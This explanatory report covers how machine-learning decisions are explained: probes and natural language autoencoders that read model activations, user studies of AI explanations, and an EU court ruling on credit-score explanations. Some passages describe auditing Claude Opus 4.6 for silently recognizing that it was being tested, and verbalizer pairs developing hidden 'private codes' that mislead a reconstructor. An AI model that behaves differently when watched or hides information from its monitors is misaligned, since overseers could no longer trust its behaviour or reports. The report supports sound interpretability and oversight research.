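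Patil acknowledges that he measures agreement with an outside standard, not faithfulness to DeepSeek-R1's own decision process. The coefficients describe only the linear classifier, and DeepSeek-R1 may reach the same labels from different words.

Patil also tested whether the words affect DeepSeek-R1's answers by deleting them from the news articles. The model's accuracy was 85.4% after he deleted random words, 84.8% after he deleted supporting words, and 87.7% after he deleted opposing words. The opposing words evidently caused some of the model's errors. Accuracy without the supporting words was about the same as on the complete articles (84.7%), so the model usually didn't need them. This experiment queries DeepSeek-R1 itself, but it tests the words that the linear classifier picked. To test the explanations, Patil would have to delete the words that each explanation cites and check whether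 DeepSeek-R1 changes its answer.

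## Reading a model's activations with probes and with generated text

Deleting words from a text shows what a language model's answer depends on, but not how the model got from the text to the answer. To study how, researchers record activations, the vectors that a network computes at each layer as it processes an input. They read these vectors in two ways, which correspond to this report's two kinds of explanation. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests an activation for one property chosen in advance. An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to describe an activation in ordinary sentences.

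### A decision boundary through the activations

To build a probe for whether a film review is positive, an analyst runs the network on labeled reviews and records the activation h at one layer for each of them. The analyst then fits a logistic regression, the same type of formula as the loan model, with the numbers in h as its inputs:

log-odds = w·h + b

Here w·h is the sum of each number in h multiplied by its weight. The probe's decision boundary is the set of activations for which w·h + b = 0. Suppose an activation had only two numbers (real ones have thousands) and the fitted formula were 2·h1 − h2 − 0.5. The activation (0.9, 0.3) would have log-odds of 1.0, or a probability of about 0.73 that the review is positive.

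The analyst can measure how often the probe is wrong on new reviews. But the decision boundary is the probe's, not the network's. A lender's network might separate good applicants from bad ones, while a probe on the same activations separates residents of the harbor district from everyone else. The probe shows that the activations contain information about the district, whether or not the network uses it.

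### How a natural language autoencoder works

Training a verbalizer is harder because nobody knows the correct description of an activation. One approach, the activation oracle, is a language model that learns to answer questions about activations from cases in which researchers already know the answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers by translating each description back into an activation. Their natural language autoencoder, developed at Anthropic, works as follows:

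1. Run the target model on a text and record its activation h at one token (a word or part of a word), usually in a layer about two thirds of the way through the network.
2. Insert h into the prompt of the verbalizer, a copy of the target model, where a token's vector would normally go. The verbalizer then generates four or five short passages of text.
3. Give only this text to the reconstructor, a second copy of the target model that stops at the layer h came from. Its output, after a learned linear adjustment, is an estimate ĥ of the original activation.
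4. Compute the error, which is the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖².
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to produce descriptions with a small error.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of h from the mean activation)

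A method that always returned the mean activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the score is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8 on three of Anthropic's Claude models.

The error does not depend on whether the text is true, or even readable. The researchers therefore start with a preliminary training stage. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarizes what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one, and the verbalizer and reconstructor learn from these summaries. This stage alone gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. In some early runs without it, the text became garbled while the reconstruction score went up. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's output close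 to its earlier style.

### Tests of the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions are related to what the model does next. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to write a second line ending in "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese in the description, reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The intervention worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes.

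The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment addressed this possibility. The model's instructions rewarded even numbers, and when the user asked for an odd number, the model nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. The researchers warn that this behavior is brittle and appears not to occur in the public version of the model.

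The researchers also tested whether the verbalizer's wording carried hidden information. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly.

Many individual claims in the generated descriptions are false, however. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes and for claims that recur across neighboring tokens, and confirm their findings by other means.

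Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the answer began, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction cannot show that a description is true. They give the example of an activation described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part of the description identifies the activation, which may be enough to reconstruct it. The second part is a claim about what the activation does, and a false claim would score as well as a true one if its wording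 led the reconstructor to produce the same activation.

In the loan example, reconstruction can be perfect even if every description is false. Suppose the network has one activation for applicants with low incomes and another for those with high incomes. A verbalizer could write "lives in the harbor district" for the first and "lives in the hill district" for the second. A reconstructor that had learned this pairing would recover both activations exactly, even if the network had never received an address.

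A clause that adds nothing to the reconstruction is less of a danger than Šekrst and Geld's example suggests, because descriptions have a limited length and training favors informative words. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this by adding "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary in the first training stage. The main training removed the sentence within 100 steps. False clauses that help the reconstruction, like the one about the harbor district, are the greater problem, because removing them would make the reconstruction worse.

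Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that a claim's truth affects reconstruction. When they deleted single claims, the reconstruction error rose more for true claims than for false ones, although the results were noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that all these claims were about the input text, not about what the activation does. Deleting a false claim related to the text also raised the error more than deleting an unrelated one, which suggests that the reconstructor responds to closeness in topic. The reply is convincing for claims about the model's processing, since the deletion test included none.

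Šekrst and Geld would test such claims by intervention. In earlier work that they describe, researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers suppressed an internal feature for Texas and substituted one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The rabbit experiment is the same kind of test. Šekrst and Geld accept it as evidence, but point out that the change in the model's behavior, not the reconstruction score, confirmed the claim.

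For some claims an intervention is not enough. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions to detect whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognized that it was in a test without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if any description referred to a test. The rate was 4% in ordinary coding sessions and above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own text. The rate tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

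Šekrst and Geld object that an activation encoding "this prompt looks artificial" would behave the same way as a belief about being tested. The experiments do not distinguish the two. A developer who only wants to know whether a safety test resembles real use may not need to distinguish them, but claiming that the model *believes* it is being tested requires more evidence.

### Picking one activation out of a thousand

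Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar system, and his results show how different identifying an activation can be from describing it. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, a verbalizer for the language model Qwen3-8B described 1,000 activations, and a second model turned each description back into a vector. In 95.7% of cases, the original activation nearest to that vector was the correct one. Chalnev cautions that this mostly confirms that the round trip from activation to text and back works. Giving each activation its own number from 000 to 999 would score 100% on this test without describing any of them.

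The descriptions often had the right structure but the wrong content. In a word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, one description referred to Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev also fitted linear probes to the same activations for six yes-or-no questions and had GPT-5 answer the same questions from the descriptions. These are the percentages of correct answers for activations at the last token of each text:

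| Property | Linear probe | Generated description |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 88.5 | 72.5 |
| Gender of the person in a biography | 81.0 | 61.3 |
| News about sports or not | 94.2 | 91.5 |
| Past tense or not | 97.5 | 94.5 |
| Singular or plural | 96.2 | 88.5 |
| Language of the text | 99.5 | 50.7 |

The probes were more accurate on all six, and remained so when Chalnev averaged over every token. Training the verbalizer on texts in several languages raised the last figure to 78.5%, still well below the probe's. The comparison gave the probes an advantage, because each was trained on labeled examples of a single property, while the verbalizer had to produce a general description within 128 tokens without being given the question. Even so, a probe is the better choice for anyone who already has a yes-or-no question and labeled examples.

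In an arithmetic test, the verbalizer's descriptions left out information that the activations contained. Chalnev recorded activations just after prompts such as "4 * 7 = ". For two-digit answers, the descriptions never gave the exact result and mostly mentioned numbers like 5, 10, 12 and 15, whatever the problem. A linear probe on activations at the same position identified the first digit every time.

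A correct number in a description would also have been ambiguous because, as Chalnev points out, a verbalizer could recover the problem from the activation, solve it, and report a result that the target model had not yet computed. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* similarly reports that many apparent successes of activation oracles come from paraphrasing text near the activation.

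Guessing at the surrounding text cannot explain all of what verbalizers describe. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave verbalizers vectors that no text had produced. They took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman", then did the same for thousands of other analogies. When the activations were taken at the words themselves, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the expected word, such as "queen", and almost none mentioned the subtracted word. The descriptions therefore depend on the vector itself, at least for content as simple as a single word.

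### Independent reconstructors and fresh probes

If a false description can still identify an activation, a verbalizer first trained on false statements should still allow good reconstruction. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, using false statements that Claude wrote about each text for the first training stage. This system explained 68% of the variance, against 70% for one trained as usual, although 99.3% of its claims were false or implausible. Even in the usual system, only 7.6% of claims were plausible, down from 21% before the main training.

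Part of the reason may be that even the false statements usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. A version trained only on the passage about that word explained 67% of the variance. Larger models are more accurate, as the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show, but that system explained only 61% of the variance. Explaining more variance therefore does not mean that one model's text is more accurate than another's.

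*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) took descriptions from a published autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, replaced one specific claim at a time with a false one, and measured how much worse the autoencoder reconstructed the activations. The reconstruction score, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, averaged 0.84 on the unchanged descriptions. Replacing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. That percentage is a lower bound on the share of claims that reflect information in the activations, because the test often misses information known to be present. Probes fitted independently of the autoencoder identified the general topic about three times as accurately as specific facts. Many of the specifics in the descriptions were probably not in the activations.

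Dingeto generated stories and marketplace scenes from templates, so he knew the facts in each one. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed what he calls private codes, false wording that the reconstruction depended on. When he substituted a reconstructor that had never been exposed to the pair's output, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from between 53% and 89% to between 8% and 23%, while true claims kept their effect. One code used a detail that the target model had not yet processed, so the text could not have been reporting it.

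This is the harbor-district problem in a working system, and it also shows that the paraphrasing test can miss some codes. Rewriting "lives in the harbor district" as "has a home near the harbor" keeps the false claim, so a code that uses the ordinary meanings of words can survive paraphrasing. Dingeto demonstrated the codes only on artificial texts, and they may be rarer in large models trained on varied material. Checking descriptions with an independent reconstructor would help to show whether they are.

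Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model so that chosen facts remain readable by a linear probe. On the small language model Pythia-160M, a fresh probe scored a true claim above a false one 96% of the time with this training and 82% without it. When an adversary rewrote descriptions to include lies while keeping the reconstruction score high, the rate was 95% with the training and 51%, about chance, without it. The method protects only facts chosen beforehand, and it requires control over the model's training. Dingeto also tested only whether claims match the content of an activation, not whether they correctly describe its role in the computation.

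### Knowledge the model does not state when asked

A description of a model's activations can contain many errors and still give a user useful information that they could not get by asking the model. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for facts that Qwen3-8B fails to report although its activations seem to contain them. They chose the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. They asked Qwen3-8B about each fact using 32 different wordings, first with the text and then with only the descriptions of four to eight activations from that text. For almost every wording, Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the descriptions.

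This is evidence that the descriptions are more than plausible filler. But all three facts concern the text and its author, so they fall under what Šekrst and Geld call identifying an activation. The result also depends on how poorly the target model answers directly. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone than Qwen3-8B was with either source.

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether a description of an activation reveals the cause of an answer. Qwen3-8B received 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square marking the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When it answered the last question wrongly, the researchers removed the square and asked again to find out whether the square had caused the error. A separate language model had to infer the cause from a description of the activation at the last square. Its scores improved during the first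 100 training steps, but not with further training or a better training method.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. They cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several activation-based methods, including these autoencoders, predicted the effects of changing the prompt no better than the transcript alone did.

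Longer training can make the descriptions less useful. Bazzani and Mossing found that scores for naming a book's period, or a technique that fits a mathematical problem, rose and then fell while the reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true claims during a short final stage made the descriptions considerably more accurate, but applying this reward throughout training made the text vague and evasive.

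### The limits of probes

A probe tests only for a property its designer chose, so its output cannot include an unrelated, made-up detail, but it also cannot reveal a property the designer didn't think of. Before the Russian answers appeared, nobody had a reason to fit a probe for "the user's first language is Russian". Blasi Núñez and colleagues note that methods with a fixed set of possible answers cannot express a concept outside that set. A linear probe can also miss information that no flat boundary separates. If a property holds when exactly one of h1 and h2 is positive, no straight line divides activations with the property from those without it.

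Probes take much less computation to run. An autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. An auditor could use generated text to discover an unexpected property in a few transcripts, then fit a probe to measure how common it is in many more. The probe would need updating if the target model were trained further. Dingeto found that probes fell to near chance after 1,500 more training steps, even though the activations still contained the information. Realigning the old and new activations restored the probes' accuracy without new labels.

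A more basic limit is that a network may not use the information a probe can read. Suppose the lender builds a small network that also receives length of employment. Its activation consists of two numbers, the log-odds from the loan formula (h1) and the length of employment (h2). A probe can read length of employment from h2 with perfect accuracy, but the last layer uses only h1, so changing h2 never changes a decision. An analyst who cited the probe as proof that length of employment affected decisions would repeat the mistake in the invented loan letter.

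Removing h2 would not fully solve the problem. If people new to their jobs tend to have low incomes, a probe could still predict employment from h1 better than by guessing. Moving the activation along the probe's weights would then change loan decisions, even though the network no longer receives employment data. An intervention shows that a direction in the activations affects the output, but the analyst still has to rule out other interpretations of that direction. Probes can also do better than guessing on networks with random weights, as the tests on BERT showed.

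Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, combine open-ended reading with an intervention. Their method uses a language model to propose phrases for an activation, then ranks the phrases by how well they match the activation. For a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, the highest-ranked phrase was "black hole", a concept the model needs to reach the answer "event horizon". When they replaced the representation of such a concept with another concept's, the models' answers shifted towards those that fit the replacement. The better of two versions of the method ranked the expected concept in its top ten for 54.5% of 2,400 prompts, averaged over five models.

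## Experiments with people who use the explanations

An accurate explanation of a model can still be useless to the person who reads it. Suppose a loan officer receives the classifier's decision on each application with an explanation, and can overrule it. Over time, the officer might learn to predict whom the classifier will refuse, notice mistaken refusals, make better decisions overall, or merely feel better informed. Researchers have measured all four outcomes, and an explanation that improves one often does not improve another.

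### Predicting the model's output

Hase and Bansal designed their simulatability tests so that students could not get the answer from the explanation. In the forward test, each student studied 16 inputs with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. The student then studied the same 16 inputs with explanations added and repeated the predictions. The change in accuracy measures the effect of the explanations, although part of any gain could come from studying the examples twice. Hase and Bansal also balanced the inputs by whether the model was right, so that guessing the true label would not help.

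Before seeing the explanations, students correctly predicted 63% of the outputs for film reviews and 71% for the income table. Of five methods tested on both kinds of data, only LIME produced a clear gain, the 11.25 points on the income table mentioned earlier, with a margin of error of 8.83. Another method showed students the decision boundary directly, as a series of single edits that moved an input across it. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points for the reviews and rose by 5.3 for the income table, both well within the margin of error.

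When Hase and Bansal grouped the same responses by type of test, the only clear gain was a 9.5-point rise in accuracy in counterfactual simulation, with a model that classifies inputs by comparing them with stored examples. This brings the total to two clear results in 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one at the usual 5% threshold.

The sample was also small. The students completed 39 tests across ten combinations of method and data, so each combination had only three or four students and the study could easily have missed a useful method. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) randomly assigned 1,250 people to five conditions, and groups of about 250 can reveal much smaller effects. Four groups saw apartment prices predicted by a linear model that had two or eight features and either visible or hidden coefficients. The fifth group worked without a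 model.

There is less evidence on whether text helps people predict a model's output. Martens and colleagues (2025) built XAIstories, a system in which a language model turns SHAP values or counterfactuals into a short narrative. According to the summary in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), people who read narratives instead of raw SHAP output tended to do much better on an objective test of how well they understood the model's reasoning, but were no more or less likely to agree with its decisions. Hong and Roth compared more formats, but a language model made the predictions, so their results may not carry over to people.

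### Catching the model's errors

A loan officer who can predict that a classifier will refuse an application may still fail to notice when the refusal is wrong. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, studied this in three experiments with university students, who were paid for each correct answer. Two experiments used RAVEN puzzles, in which a person chooses which of eight images completes a visual pattern. The third used logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test.

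In the first experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI system's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either text from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the image regions that influenced DCNet, a network trained on such puzzles. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer but did not improve further with the explanation (48.8%). Average confidence on a five-point scale barely changed with the answer (3.66 before, 3.61 after) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation. The design may understate what explanations can do, because people saw them only after committing to an answer twice.

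The second experiment divided 100 people into five groups of 20. One group worked alone, and the others received the AI's answer, either by itself or with a text explanation, a heatmap, or the probability that the AI assigned to each option. Everyone solved ten puzzles, and for the groups with AI support, the AI was right on six and wrong on four. Cohen and colleagues measured how often people agreed with the AI when it was right, and how often they chose the correct answer when it was wrong.

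People who read text explanations recovered from 16.2% of the errors, and people who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5%. Each group had 20 people who faced four errors each, so these rates correspond to 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80. The test across all four AI-supported groups gave a p-value of .055, just above the usual .05 threshold for significance. Cohen, Feng and Bloch claimed in an earlier abstract that explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from errors and that probabilities did significantly better. The revised paper describes the difference as not statistically significant and also reports no significant differences in accuracy among the four groups.

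The weaker claim is the right one, both because of the p-value and because the groups differed in more than the type of explanation they saw. The text came from Claude and the probabilities from DCNet. The researchers chose a separate set of puzzles for each group, so that each AI was right on six and wrong on four, which gave the two groups different errors to catch. Recovery also required finding the correct answer. People working alone solved only 24.6% of the puzzles, so someone who rightly distrusted the AI would often have picked another wrong image. The probabilities could help people find the correct answer by showing the AI's second choice, whereas the text supported only one answer. Any of these differences could have contributed to the 21-point gap.

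The LSAT experiment, with 80 people in four groups, reversed the pattern. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, the text and the probabilities, so this comparison is cleaner. The researchers took the expert explanations from an earlier study. These are the percentages for each group:

| Task and support | Agreement when the AI was right | Recovery when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
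| Puzzles, text explanation | 84.2 | 16.2 | 57.0 |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8 | 37.5 | 60.5 |
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| LSAT, text explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |
| LSAT, expert explanation | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |

On the LSAT questions, only the group given generated text did better than the AI's 60%, and they still missed more than half of the AI's errors. Their advantage in accuracy is large, but the evidence on recovery is less certain because Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic, 22.30, for both measures. The two would hardly ever give identical values, so one of the figures is probably a copying error.

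Cohen and colleagues suggest that text suits a verbal task better than a visual one, but acknowledge that the experiments also differed in model, explanations and probabilities. Another possible reason is that they prompted the models differently. They asked Claude to justify the answer it considered best, but asked ChatGPT-5 for a short comment on every answer choice. If participants read a comment on each choice, they could compare the case for the AI's answer with the case for the others, which may have mattered more than whether the task was visual.

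### Making better decisions

Recovering from errors is only part of making good decisions, because someone who overrules the AI more often will also reject some of its correct answers. Marusich and colleagues therefore measured the overall accuracy of 320 people recruited online. Each participant judged 20 cases, deciding either whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o supplied predictions that were right in roughly 70% of cases. Some participants saw only the prediction, and others also read an explanation by GPT-4o in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

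The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. An unplanned analysis suggests that much of this increase came from cases in which the AI was wrong. Among participants who saw only the prediction, 30% outperformed the AI, compared with 31% of those given neutral explanations and 23% and 24% of those given the two persuasive styles, but these differences were not significant.

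An experiment of this size could easily miss a small gain in accuracy. Suppose explanations made people follow the AI 5 percentage points more often, whether it was right or wrong. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, accuracy would rise by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. The officer would be no better at telling good predictions from bad ones. The gain would come from deferring more often to an AI that is usually right, and a lender that wanted only this gain could remove the officer and let the AI decide.

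iStart's press report *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a similar pattern in another experiment, which used more realistic material. Evaluators screened real submissions to a social-project competition run through MIT Solve. Recommendations from a language model improved their decisions, but adding a narrative explanation only made them follow the recommendations more often.

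Statistical accounts have a mixed record too. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Jesus and colleagues in which people were less accurate with LIME or SHAP than with the raw data alone. It also cites a study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations led people to accept more wrong recommendations without improving the joint performance of person and AI. However, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) cites experiments by Senoner and colleagues in which saliency maps helped experts find manufacturing defects and read medical images. Such a map directs experts to a particular spot, which they can then examine and judge for themselves.

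To credit an explanation with an improvement, researchers have to compare people who see it with people who see only the AI's answer, not just with people working alone. In Cohen and colleagues' second experiment, people with text explanations solved 57% of the puzzles and people working alone solved about 25%, but people who saw only the AI's answer did about as well as those with explanations.

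### Feeling informed

Truss and colleagues asked 128 people to rate how well they understood an AI system and how much they trusted it. The participants saw visual explanations from seven scenarios, including SHAP and LIME plots and saliency maps, with and without accompanying text. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol had written the text from the images and some background information. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26, both on five-point scales. It helped in every scenario, and it helped people with little experience of such plots most.

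The experiment collected these ratings but did not test whether people understood the systems any better. A statistical analysis linked much of the gain in trust to the gain in perceived understanding, which fits the idea that people trust what they believe they understand.

Studies that do test comprehension can find that it goes with lower trust. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared six ways of displaying explanations of biased models. Comprehension scores were highest with LIME (41.2) and one type of SHAP plot (39.7), and lowest with Anchors (23.0), which explains a prediction with an if-then rule. Participants who understood the display better tended to have less trust, largely because they were more likely to perceive the bias. A loan officer who sees that a classifier penalizes applicants from one district ought to trust it less. A developer who judged explanations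 by how much they raised trust would prefer displays that made the bias harder to notice.

People do like written explanations. Marusich and colleagues report that general users found the XAIstories narratives more convincing than the SHAP output alone in 93% of cases and than the counterfactuals alone in 90%. Experts who assessed explanations against European data-protection law in *The explanation dialogues* (2025) disagreed about SHAP plots. One called a plot "somewhat useful" and another "too difficult for me". A participant who found the graphics confusing asked for more detail or examples and said that written text was usually easier to understand than plots.

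Such preferences can match performance. In both of Cohen and colleagues' group experiments, the form of support with the highest accuracy also received the highest average ratings for understanding, clarity and trust. That form was the display of probabilities for the puzzles and the generated text for the LSAT questions. But the students' ratings in Hase and Bansal's tests were no guide to performance, and in Cohen and colleagues' first experiment confidence rose without a gain in accuracy. A developer cannot tell from ratings alone whether they match performance.

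### Wording and content

People might respond to a text explanation because of what it tells them or because of how it reads. Marusich and colleagues tried to vary only the wording by giving GPT-4o the same case each time and changing the last instruction in the prompt. The texts were similar in length and reading level. The researchers had predicted that people would follow the AI more when the wording was more persuasive, but people followed it most often when the text was neutral or mildly persuasive, and less often when it used the extreme style. Having an explanation seems to have mattered more than how persuasive it was.

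This separation is imperfect because the extreme texts contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put readers off, and GPT-4o was free to cite different facts in different styles. A cleaner method is to compare a real explanation with a placebo, a text that looks like an explanation but has no useful content. Lukassen and colleagues cite experiments by Shymanski and colleagues (2025) in which users found placebo explanations as satisfying as ones they could act on. Lukassen and colleagues' own placebo test gave a matching result, with any added text raising confidence, but it used language models instead of human readers.

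Other researchers also use language models as cheap substitutes for participants. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) prompts a model to "Pretend you are a participant in a user study" and compares its results with a ranking already established with people, in which counterfactual explanations come first, causal ones second and no explanation last. Even a perfect match with that ranking would not show how a person would respond to a new kind of explanation, or how large the effect would be.

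The best test of wording would show readers the same prediction explained as an attribution, as a plain description and as a narrative. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) contains suitable material. For a credit applicant aged 22 who asks for 3,632 euros, it gives the SHAP values, a description that lists them in order of size, and a narrative that connects them. In the narrative, the size of the loan pushes the decision toward bad credit risk, and the applicant's age is "the strongest counterweight".

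Cedro and Martens compared explanation methods using formulas and did not show these versions to readers. One formula measures how much harder a text becomes for a language model to predict when its sentences are shuffled. Shuffling made the narrative 52% less predictable and the description 40% less, which they take as a sign that sentence order carries more meaning in the narrative. They leave it to future user studies to test whether narratives help people understand a model or make more accurate decisions.

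The formulas also don't measure whether a narrative agrees with the attribution. Cedro and Martens print the text that XAIstories, one of their two best-ranked methods, produced for the same applicant. The text is clear and connected, but it reverses the direction of the two most important factors. It suggests that the large loan amount may signal confidence in repayment, and it treats the applicant's youth as a possible concern that other factors outweighed. In the SHAP values, the amount counted against the applicant and the age counted in the applicant's favor.

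Researchers have to measure wording and content separately, because a reader might well find such a narrative more convincing than the list of numbers even though it gets attributions wrong. This one example does not show how often narratives make such errors. Incorrect explanations can also do harm when the decision itself is right. Truss and colleagues cite experiments in which people who received correct advice with incorrect explanations picked up flawed ways of reasoning and kept using them after the AI was gone.

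### When a reader can check an explanation

People can notice that the narrative disagrees with the SHAP values only if they have both, so whether they catch a bad explanation depends on what they can compare it with.

Sun reports a fact-checking experiment with 208 crowdworkers. An AI system judged claims, and participants could open the documents it had used. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the system was uncertain, and a third saw only a number for the uncertainty. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as their most useful source of information, regardless of whether the AI was right, whether it was certain, and whether they had an explanation. People who said they relied heavily on the AI tended to use the explanations more, while those who said they relied on it less tended to use the documents. The experiment does not show whether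 reliance affected what people read or the reverse, because participants chose what to read and reported their own reliance.

A fact-checker who reads "the report gives a figure of 12%, not 20%" can open the report to check. Many LSAT explanations can be checked the same way because they make claims about an argument on the screen. But a reader who confirms these claims about the evidence learns nothing about how the AI reached its answer, though this does not matter to someone who only wants the right answer. ChatGPT-5 might have chosen an answer for some other reason and then written a correct analysis of the argument.

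Suppose a lender writes to a refused loan applicant, "Your income is below the average for our applicants, and this was the main reason for our decision." The applicant can check the claim about income against a payslip and a published average, but has no evidence about whether income was the main reason. The applicant may even believe the second claim because the first turned out to be true. A statement that income contributed −1.2 to the log-odds would be no easier for the applicant to verify.

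Marusich and colleagues' participants were in a similar position. They could check in the table that a student studied five to ten hours a week, but not whether GPT-4o had based its prediction on that number. They could learn only slowly, from feedback after each case, whether study time was a good guide to passing. This may be part of why the explanations made them follow the AI more often without making them more accurate.

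An explanation helps a reader catch errors only if checking it is easier than doing the task without it. The explanations of the RAVEN puzzles described shapes that everyone could see, yet people who read them recovered from only 16.2% of the AI's errors. To check an explanation, they had to trace a rule through eight images, which is nearly as hard as solving the puzzle, and most people could not solve these puzzles alone.

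A person needs to be able to query the model to check a claim about the model itself. Truss and colleagues describe TalkToModel, which lets people ask questions about a model in ordinary language and answers them using the model and its data. They report that conversational systems of this kind have improved people's performance on objective tasks, but note that such systems assume users know what to ask.

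## What credit decisions show about the explanation owed to a person

Borrowers who are refused credit can seldom query the lender's model, so what they learn depends largely on what the law requires the lender to disclose. Lenders and credit agencies already have to give reasons for scores, and the standards for those reasons differ between the European Union and the United States.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

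In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what people may demand to know about an automated assessment. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, identified in court papers as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company objected in court that trade secrecy entitled it to withhold anything beyond what it had already told her.

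Dun & Bradstreet had told CK her score and that certain socio-demographic data had counted equally towards it. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but Dun & Bradstreet sent her nothing more. The city council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had done enough, so CK challenged the council's decision in court.

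The Vienna court that heard CK's challenge noticed that, according to the information she had received, her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment had found her unfit for a bill of €10 a month. The explanation seemed to describe a different calculation from the one behind the refusal. The court could notice this only because the explanation came with a score that implied a different result. If Dun & Bradstreet had written only that it had considered CK's "overall circumstances", the court would have had nothing to compare with the refusal.

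An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed giving CK enough information to recompute her score: the data used about her, the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court feared that companies could supply incorrect information if there were no way to check it, and asked the Court of Justice what European law required.

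### The procedure and principles actually applied

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. The judges compared translations of "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese words mean useful and the Romanian word means relevant, while the English and German words can mean both intelligible and of some value. They decided that these meanings complement each other. They also considered that people need the information to exercise their right to contest such a decision, which they can hardly do without understanding the reasons for it.

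The Court of Justice concluded that a company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. The explanation must therefore be faithful to the procedure the company used, and a non-specialist must be able to follow it. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had reached the actual result and, if that result differed from the one based on equal weighting, why it differed. The invented loan letter would fail this standard because the lender's model did not use length of employment.

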